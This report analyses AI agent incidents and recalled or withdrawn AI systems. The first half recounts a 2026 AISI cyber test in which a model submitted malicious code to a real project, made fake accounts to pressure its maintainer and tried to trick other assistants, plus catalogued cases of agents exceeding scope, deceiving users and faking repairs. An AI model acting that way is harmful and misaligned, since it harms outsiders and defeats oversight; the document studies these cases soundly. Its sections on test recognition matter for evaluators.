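In July 2026 AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had some of their safety filters switched off.

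AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. AISI eventually identified 19 instances of unsanctioned action by the two models, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

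The design of the test probably contributed. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that it had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them without an apparent solution, and that this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't specifically told the models not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

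### Replaying the attack

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's study of the incident, tested whether a belief that they were characters explained the attack.

A model can handle only so much text at once, so during long tasks the software periodically has it summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited it to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue its task from each edited summary with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it direct questions from the same point about the maintainer and the limits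 of the exercise.

Mythos 5's answers changed with the evidence. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

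Researchers replayed seven models, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in circumstances where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

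To find out whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, the researchers also built 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
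| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that scored zero did so for mostly different reasons. Opus 5.5 treated the attack as forbidden or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited how hard it would be. GPT-5.5 might well have attacked more often if the attack had been easier.

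Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better training or from better recognition of tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which.

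In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it takes its surroundings to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such conduct as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated when the target was a real person.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

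METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The list contained 44 incidents as of June 2026, before the events in Philadelphia and at AISI.

METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models and three from OpenAI. These counts reflect which company publishes detailed accounts more than whose agents misbehave most.

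Each incident gets two grades, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and one for deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the task's bounds, and the highest is for agents that resisted an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same and how hard the deception would have been to discover. Opus 4.7 is an odd choice of judge because seven of the incidents come from its own system card.

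Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. But an incident would be much less likely to reach the list if the agent had erased the evidence. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never noticed.

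### Searching social media for misbehaving agents

Users also see agents misbehave, and some post screenshots. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, tried to collect these systematically. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a search of the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misconduct or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

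The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5, then merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

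The researchers call the 698 cases "scheming-related", a category that includes misaligned conduct without any concealment. Of these, 516 scored 5, which the rubric allows when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report has credibility problems. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used software library, then published a blog post shaming the human maintainer who rejected it. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which hadn't been written to produce anything like this.

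Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. They agreed with each other at 0.70 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined judgement at 0.77, the best of nine models. But the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, while only about one post in 200 passed in the full collection. If Opus 4.6 wrongly passed just one irrelevant post in 400, roughly 450 of the 895 posts that passed would be false alarms, and a check on 52 posts would be unlikely to detect an error rate that small.

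Users can also fake a screenshot or leave out what they told the agent beforehand. Shared chat links are harder to fake, but they seldom cover agents that work on someone's computer. The scoring instructions penalised jokes, promotions and ordinary errors, and the researchers accept that some inauthentic reports will have got through. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines and nobody can confirm every report.

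The researchers' most widely reported finding was that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more discussion of the subject doesn't easily account for the increase. Greater use of agents might account for it. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, the same failure rate per task would produce a similar rise in incidents. The researchers mention this possibility, and also that people may have become more likely to post good evidence. X has no record of how much people used agents, which would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

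Even so, the method found many events that journalists would have ignored. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which is based on news reports, logged the whole study as a single incident titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*.

### From conduct to motive

"Scheming" and METR's description of agents that "deliberately" acted against their users both imply a motive. A transcript shows what an agent did and sometimes what it wrote while reasoning. Calling the conduct deliberate requires ruling out that the agent misunderstood its situation or hadn't been told its limits.

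Some cases in the social media study look like simple misunderstanding. A user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the agent misinterpreted the instruction. In another case, an agent with access to a user's email kept deleting or archiving hundreds of messages despite repeated commands to stop. Those commands were clear, but judging the case also requires knowing when the software passed them to the model, which a screenshot may not show.

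Google DeepMind distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by whether the system had the relevant information. In Anthropic's four security incidents, the models' instructions falsely said they had no internet access. SecurityWeek reports that in one of the four, the model treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and considered that they might belong to someone else in only 1%. The model also tried repeatedly to abandon the task. On that evidence, confusion is a good explanation of what happened.

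The evidence for Mythos 5 is different because two organisations corrected the false information and ran the model again. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its own incidents to make clear that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. AISI's replays had the same result. Ignorance that the setting was real therefore can't be the whole cause of the model's conduct.

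Vague instructions explain more of the attack. In AISI's replays, 16 pieces of evidence that a real person would suffer didn't reduce the attacks, but one explicit prohibition reduced them from every run to three of 25. This suggests that Mythos 5 responded much more to rules about its task than to the likely consequences for other people. A clear rule in July might therefore have prevented the attack, although the model still attacked in three runs despite the prohibition. That prohibition was in the model's own summary, and one from the user might have had more effect.

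It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 "knew" it was attacking a real person. It answered correctly when asked, but the question may have prompted it to consider something it otherwise wouldn't have. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs in the replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A person who would see the danger if asked, but never thinks about it, is reckless or negligent rather than deceitful.

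Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" best describes how the models argued about whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human developers use such assistants too. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

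The one-sided errors have another possible explanation. Developers train and test models largely in artificial environments, so a model could learn to expect one everywhere and make the same mistake whether or not it helped with its task. The researchers could separate the two explanations by adding cases in which the model would have to stop if it believed the target was simulated. If the model then made bad arguments that the target was real, motive would be the better explanation.

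Even if the reasoning was motivated, the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. Anthropic found that in its four incidents the models never departed from the exercise or tried to hide evidence of what they had done. Mythos 5's fake accounts in the AISI test were deceptive, but they also served the exercise. AISI's researchers favour this explanation too, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't know how the companies trained the models.

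Ordinary users can't replay a run with one fact changed to find out why an agent did something, so they usually ask it. Several entries in the social media study rely partly on the agent's answer. One agent "admitted" to a "control bias" after its user challenged a recommendation that would have kept it in charge of other agents. Another said it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry". Such confessions are weak evidence of motive because the model writes them afterwards, in reply to an accusation, and they may be sycophantic.

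## AI medical devices recalled in the United States

METR's catalogue and the search of X both count agents that misbehaved, but nobody knows how many others ran without trouble. The record of AI medical devices in the United States is more complete. Companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell these devices, and the FDA publishes both a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls. Anyone can therefore calculate the share of listed devices that have been recalled.

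The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Many of these are programs that analyse medical images, for example to find tumours a doctor might overlook. The FDA compiles the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and doesn't consider it comprehensive, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

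### What counts as a recall

A company recalls a device because it is defective, could be a risk to health, or both. According to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, the company can remove the device from the places that use or sell it, or correct it there. A correction may be a repair, a changed setting or a new label, and users can often keep the device in service. Cruise similarly recalled its taxis by changing their software.

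Companies start most recalls voluntarily, but they must tell the FDA about any correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall if a company refuses, but rarely has done so. It grades each recall from Class I (a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death) to Class III (unlikely to cause any harm), and closes it once the company has dealt with the problem.

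A recall is an imperfect sign of abandonment. Many recalled devices stay in use, and companies have abandoned some devices without recalling them. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, cite Essure, a sterilisation device that raised major safety concerns and that Bayer took off the market without a formal recall.

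### The recall rate

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked up 950 AI devices in the recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) at least once, for a total of 182 recall events. Dividing 182 by 950 would overstate the recall rate at 19%, because it counts some devices many times. The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a single fault in software shared by four scanners could produce four events.

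A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers. Other researchers have found slightly lower rates. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 5.8% for devices cleared up to July 2023. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43 recalled devices among 903. Its data end in August 2024, three months before Lee's. That gap probably doesn't explain why Lee's study found 17 more recalled devices, so the two teams may have matched devices to recall records differently.

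| Devices | Authorised | Recalled at least once | Recall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI devices, followed to November 2024 (Lee) | 950 | 60 | 6.3% |
| AI devices, followed to August 2024 (Ren) | 903 | 43 | 4.8% |
| All devices cleared by the usual route in 2008–2017, followed to 2019 (Dubin) | 28,246 | 3,012 | 10.7% |
| Radiology devices from the same years (Dubin) | 3,577 | 577 | 16.1% |

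AI devices may be no safer than others. They look safer than average in this table, but they have also been on the market for less time. By Reuters' figures, the FDA authorised as many AI devices between 2023 and September 2025 as in all the years before, so over a quarter of Lee's 950 had probably been on the market for less than two years. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimate that companies recall 3.4% of AI devices within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. Dubin and colleagues' equivalent figure for ordinary devices is 12.6% within nine years, which would be about 7% within five years if the risk were even over time.

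Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, and this finding attracted the most attention. Lee and colleagues put this share at about double that for all devices cleared by the same route. Reuters wrongly described it as about twice the recall rate, although the 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices.

The comparison also exaggerates how early recalls come in a group of newer devices. Suppose every device has the same small chance of a first recall each year. About a tenth of first recalls will have come in the first year among devices that have been on sale for ten years, but about half among devices that have been on sale for two. The estimates that allow for age avoid this problem and still show the risk falling, from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that. So recalls of AI devices do tend to come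 early, but it's unclear whether they come earlier than recalls of other devices.

The 6.3% is the share of authorised devices with at least one recall on record, not a rate of failure per patient or per scan. A program that one clinic uses once a week counts as much as one running in a thousand hospitals, and some authorised devices may never have been sold. Lee and colleagues give the number of units recalled, including 935,063 for diagnostic or measurement errors, but not the number in use, so readers can't calculate a rate per unit either.

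The rate also misses faults that companies fixed without a recall, because Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that weren't labelled as recalls. A study cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received at least one new software version. Most of these updates were presumably routine improvements, but some may have corrected errors in results that doctors had already relied on.

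### What went wrong with the devices

Of the 182 events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 involved delayed or lost function. Most of the rest were physical or biochemical hazards. These categories do not identify what caused the faults.

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) looked at root causes in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Companies attributed 42% of 162 AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for all devices. They were still investigating another 23%, compared with 9% for all devices. "Software design" covers the whole program, so it could mean that the trained model misread an image or that ordinary code attached the result to the wrong patient. The category also doesn't separate specification failures from unreliability.

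Ren and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that problems with how people used the devices were the most common trigger for recalls. Twelve of the 43 recalled devices had a usage problem on record, but that problem may not have been the reason for the recall. In Chen's data, companies attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to user error, even though they have an obvious motive to blame users.

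### Reports too thin to show the cause

The FDA also collects reports of individual events involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Doctors and patients may report too. These reports went into a database called MAUDE, which the FDA planned to replace in May 2026.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of them. These products are not necessarily worse than the others, because their makers may have more customers or report more conscientiously. The paper attributes over 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product types account for only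 82%.

None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% didn't identify the reporter's occupation. Dates and occupations were missing more often than in reports about other devices. The missing locations matter a lot for AI because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Sometimes the maker of the glucose monitor tried to find out more, but the user refused to help or never replied.

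The labels on these reports can also mislead. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and the family's account didn't connect the death to the device in either case. One "malfunction" was an expired test strip. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the manufacturer blamed a human analyst rather than the software. Babic and colleagues had to read the written accounts to discover this, and they don't think anyone can yet do that on a large scale.

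Reuters found 1,401 reports about listed AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The share in which the AI was at fault could be higher or lower, because a report can mention software that worked properly, and a surgeon who sees a wrong position on a screen may not know whether a sensor or a model produced it. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an earlier analysis of 266 reports, in which 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms.

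Reuters' investigation included TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its then owner, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. Over the next four years or so, it received at least 100, and at least ten patients were allegedly injured. Two of them had strokes and are suing. But nobody has published the number of operations, so heavier use could explain the increase, as it could for the rise in agent incidents on X. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports are not enough to determine whether it did.

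Some failures will never appear in such reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single result proves the device wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Someone would have to compare all 100 predictions with the outcomes to see the error. Doctors may also ignore a program they find useless, and then nobody has a reason to file a report.

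### Does clinical testing prevent recalls?

Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but it doesn't have to test it prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events.

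The natural interpretation is that testing catches faults before patients encounter them. Ren and colleagues' raw numbers seem to support it, but they also show a larger difference between types of device:

| Group | Devices | Recalled | Recall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
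| Software only | 664 | 14 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 12.1% |

A scanner has many parts that can fail and have nothing to do with AI. If makers of scanners also report clinical studies less often, companies will recall untested devices more often even if testing has no effect. Suppose companies recall 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of software-only devices, tested or not. If 150 of 200 devices with hardware and 150 of 600 software-only devices are untested, companies would recall 21 of the 300 untested devices (7%) and 15 of the 500 tested ones (3%). That difference is close to the real one, even though testing has no effect in this example.

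Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, type of company and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for hardware. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. In their model, a typical device without a clinical study has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year, compared with 3.7% for one with a study. The difference is threefold in the raw numbers but only about 1.3-fold in this model, and the uncertainty range includes no effect.

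The figure of 1.3 may understate the benefit of testing, though the true benefit is probably smaller than the raw numbers suggest. The model adjusts for problems reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing leads to faults, and faults lead to reports and then recalls, this adjustment hides part of the damage done by poor testing. The statistical method is also designed to shrink weak effects towards zero.

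Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly. Company size seems at least as likely an explanation. Large companies tend to sell more units, so their customers have more chances to find a fault, and they can afford staff to track complaints and file the paperwork. A start-up with few customers could have a worse product and no recalls.

Time on the market may matter too. Lee's adjustment treats a device cleared in January 2020 the same as one cleared in 2024, although the first had over four more years for a fault to appear. Ren and colleagues avoided this by modelling the time to recall.

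Dubin and colleagues found that devices in the FDA's strictest category, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices. This is probably because the FDA requires trials for the most dangerous products, such as implantable pacemakers, so a simple comparison of recall rates can make testing look harmful. A fairer comparison would count errors per scan for programs of the same age and purpose, with and without clinical studies. That requires knowing how many scans each program has analyzed, which the FDA's databases don't record.

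## What incident databases record about withdrawn systems

Unlike medical devices, most AI systems have no regulator that keeps a list of products and recalls. The closest substitutes are public incident databases, which people or software compile mainly from news articles. Three large ones cover all kinds of AI systems, and several research teams have searched them for systems that their owners withdrew.

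### The three databases

The AI Incident Database, maintained by a coalition of academic, industrial and non-profit groups, covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*). Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide which incident each report belongs to. For example, the editors have attached several articles to an incident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. Russo and colleagues worked with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would give a figure nearly five times as high.

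The database had 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most contributors mainly submit articles they happen to come across. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a fairly small group of people reads.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository belongs to an initiative of the same name and also relies on volunteers. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Because it includes controversies, a system can have an entry before anyone has used it. Each entry has a field for how the system's developer or user responded, such as by apologising or suspending the system, which makes the repository useful for finding withdrawals.

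The third database belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and is compiled largely automatically. A news service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents (an AI system led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could have) and irrelevant news. By mid-2026 the database listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because the software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. Others aren't single events, such as the entry for the whole study of misbehaving agents on X.

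How many incidents a researcher finds depends heavily on the database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three databases to collect incidents involving children. Removing duplicates left 1,331, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

### How an event gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of their examples of a failure that probably wouldn't reach the database is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language.

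Applicants would first have to detect the harm, which is hard when each of them sees only their own refusal. They would then have to attribute it to software, though they may have dealt only with a bank clerk. Somebody would have to record the pattern, keep the record and disclose it to a journalist, a regulator or a court. A contributor or a piece of software would have to find the resulting article, which might be in a language few contributors read. Finally, the event would have to meet the database's definition of an incident.

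A chatbot that insults an American customer passes these filters much more easily, because the customer notices at once, knows that a machine did it, and posts a screenshot.

Small differences at each filter compound into a very large one. If the chatbot's insult has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and the credit-scoring failure has a 40% chance, the insult reaches the database 53% of the time (0.9⁶) and the credit-scoring failure 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). The insult is about twice as likely to pass any one filter, but about 130 times as likely to reach the database.

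A withdrawal also has to be noticed and reported before a database can record it. If an owner quietly closes a system a year after the bad publicity, the entry may describe the harm but not mention the closure. If the owner closes it before anyone outside notices a problem, there will probably be no entry.

### How a count can rise while a system gets safer

The number of entries in a year depends on how much people used the system, how often that use caused harm, and how likely each harm was to be recorded. As with METR's catalogue and the agent incidents on X, the count alone isn't enough to tell which of the three changed.

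Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the first two for one kind of harm. They estimated in how many chatbot conversations Americans sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They also searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries. The percentages and the last row below are calculated from their numbers.

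| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries per million harmful responses | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

By these estimates, harmful responses rose by two-thirds while database entries rose sixfold, so the database alone would overstate how much the problem grew. Use tripled, and the risk in any one conversation fell to 0.56 times its earlier level. The number of entries per harmful response rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, probably because journalists were paying more attention after several families had sued chatbot companies.

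The estimates are rough because only OpenAI had published suitable figures. OpenAI stated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that rate to every chatbot. The response figures come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so the share of harmful responses in ordinary ones may have been much lower than 60%. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, their model gave a 59% probability that use had risen while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

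The entries also represented very different amounts of harm. Some of the 12 from 2025 concerned one person each, while another summarised an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The researchers' software estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, compared with two the year before.

The same question matched eight entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about trends, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

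### Why owners ended the systems in AIAAIC

In October 2025, Chappidi and Singh looked for withdrawn systems in the AIAAIC repository by searching its response field for 13 words, such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal". They found 143 entries and rejected 52, mostly because the case didn't involve an AI system or because the owner had updated the system or brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems from 2016 to 2025. Owners had abandoned 77 of them (85%) after deployment, about 5% during a pilot and about 5% when the system was only a proposal.

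The 91 cases are 4.3% of all entries, but this figure may understate how often owners withdraw systems that get into trouble. The search would have missed any withdrawal that happened after a contributor last updated the entry, and any that the entry described without using the search terms.

The researchers also surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned systems and five that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Chappidi and Singh sorted the reasons in both groups, and one case could have several:

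| Reason | AIAAIC cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or protest from those affected and others | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Problems in development or performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational priorities and leadership | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

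(The text of the paper gives slightly different AIAAIC counts for four of these reasons, for example 48 instead of 45 for feedback, but the order hardly changes.)

Bias and privacy were the most common ethical concerns in the AIAAIC cases, with 41 cases each. The survey respondents mostly described ordinary project problems. Their teams couldn't get the right data, had never defined success, or found it easier to buy a product than to build one.

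There are only 17 cases, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Three of the 17 had ethical concerns, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 43%, still far below 89%. The more serious weakness is that the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so the cases may not be representative.

The two groups also differ in how far the systems had progressed. Most of the AIAAIC systems were in use when they ended, but of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey, only a chatbot for public assistance applications had been deployed. A system that was never deployed has had little chance to discriminate against anyone or provoke a protest. The contrast in the table could therefore mean that databases are more likely to include scandals, or that projects fail for different reasons before and after launch. Both are probably true, and a survey of people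 who had shut down systems already in use would help separate the two explanations.

Even in the AIAAIC cases, the owner may not have withdrawn the system because of an ethical concern. The repository collects harms and controversies, so nearly every entry will mention one. Financial reasons are harder for outsiders to see. For instance, critics had said that Stanford University's language model Alpaca produced misinformation, but the university cited maintenance costs when it took the model down.

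### Campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues went beyond the database entries to reconstruct what happened in 40 campaigns to have an algorithm withdrawn. They found the cases through the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, a Latin American database, web searches and conversations with activists and researchers. At the time of writing, 24 of the 40 systems had been abandoned in at least one place.

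The campaigns went through up to six phases, not always in order. People discover that a system exists or does harm, diagnose the problem by collecting evidence, and share what they find. A dialogue with the owner follows, then a decision to keep, repair or abandon the system. The last phase, which the researchers call death, includes whatever happens after the system ends.

One of the faster withdrawals was that of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help. An Instagram user described the harmful advice it had given her, and an executive of the association accused her of lying. Other users were outraged, the executive retracted the accusation, and the association abandoned the chatbot.

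Consumer products like Tessa tended to be withdrawn sooner than systems that an organisation uses on people who may not know about them. Cases that went through the courts took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before winning a settlement. A database of withdrawn systems will therefore record chatbots long before benefits algorithms, which will appear only if someone can afford lawyers.

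The 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate for campaigns, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields, and a campaign that nobody noticed was unlikely to qualify. They also counted a system as abandoned if one of its users had dropped it. For example, the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, but its maker, which renamed itself Geolitica, still had other cities as customers.

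Few owners explained publicly why they had abandoned a system. Those that did mostly cited the harm it had done, though an owner with a less flattering reason could have said nothing. This weakens any count of reasons taken from public sources, including Chappidi and Singh's, because for many systems the recorded reason is an outsider's inference from criticism made before the system was abandoned.

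### Cancelled public systems

Searching for cancelled systems rather than incidents turns up somewhat different cases. In 2020, Redden, Brand and colleagues asked experts about automated systems that governments had cancelled or paused, and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 such systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand (*Automating Public Services*, 2022).

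Governments had stopped 31 of these after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. These seem to involve no deployment, though the researchers warn that some police forces may have tried the technology through an outside company first. So 40 systems had definitely been used on real cases or piloted.

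Doubts within government about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 cases. Other common factors were criticism or protest from civil society (26), critical media investigations (24), legal action (19), governments' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias (13) and critical official reviews (12). Less common factors included political intervention (eight), problems with procurement or ownership (six) and a company's decision to stop offering the product (three).

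Several factors usually applied at once, and they were of different kinds. "The system didn't work" is a reason for ending it, while "a newspaper investigated" describes how the pressure arose, and the newspaper may have reported that the system didn't work. Chappidi and Singh's category for feedback and protest is ambiguous in the same way. The count of legal actions also needs careful interpretation, because nine of the 19 were city councils passing bans, which are little evidence of how any particular system behaved.

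Poor performance appears in half of Redden's cases and at most a quarter of the AIAAIC ones. The difference is probably partly due to the sources. Redden and colleagues read government reviews and audits, and for 12 of the systems they wrote detailed case studies and interviewed 23 people. A news article about a biased algorithm may not mention that the algorithm also made bad predictions.

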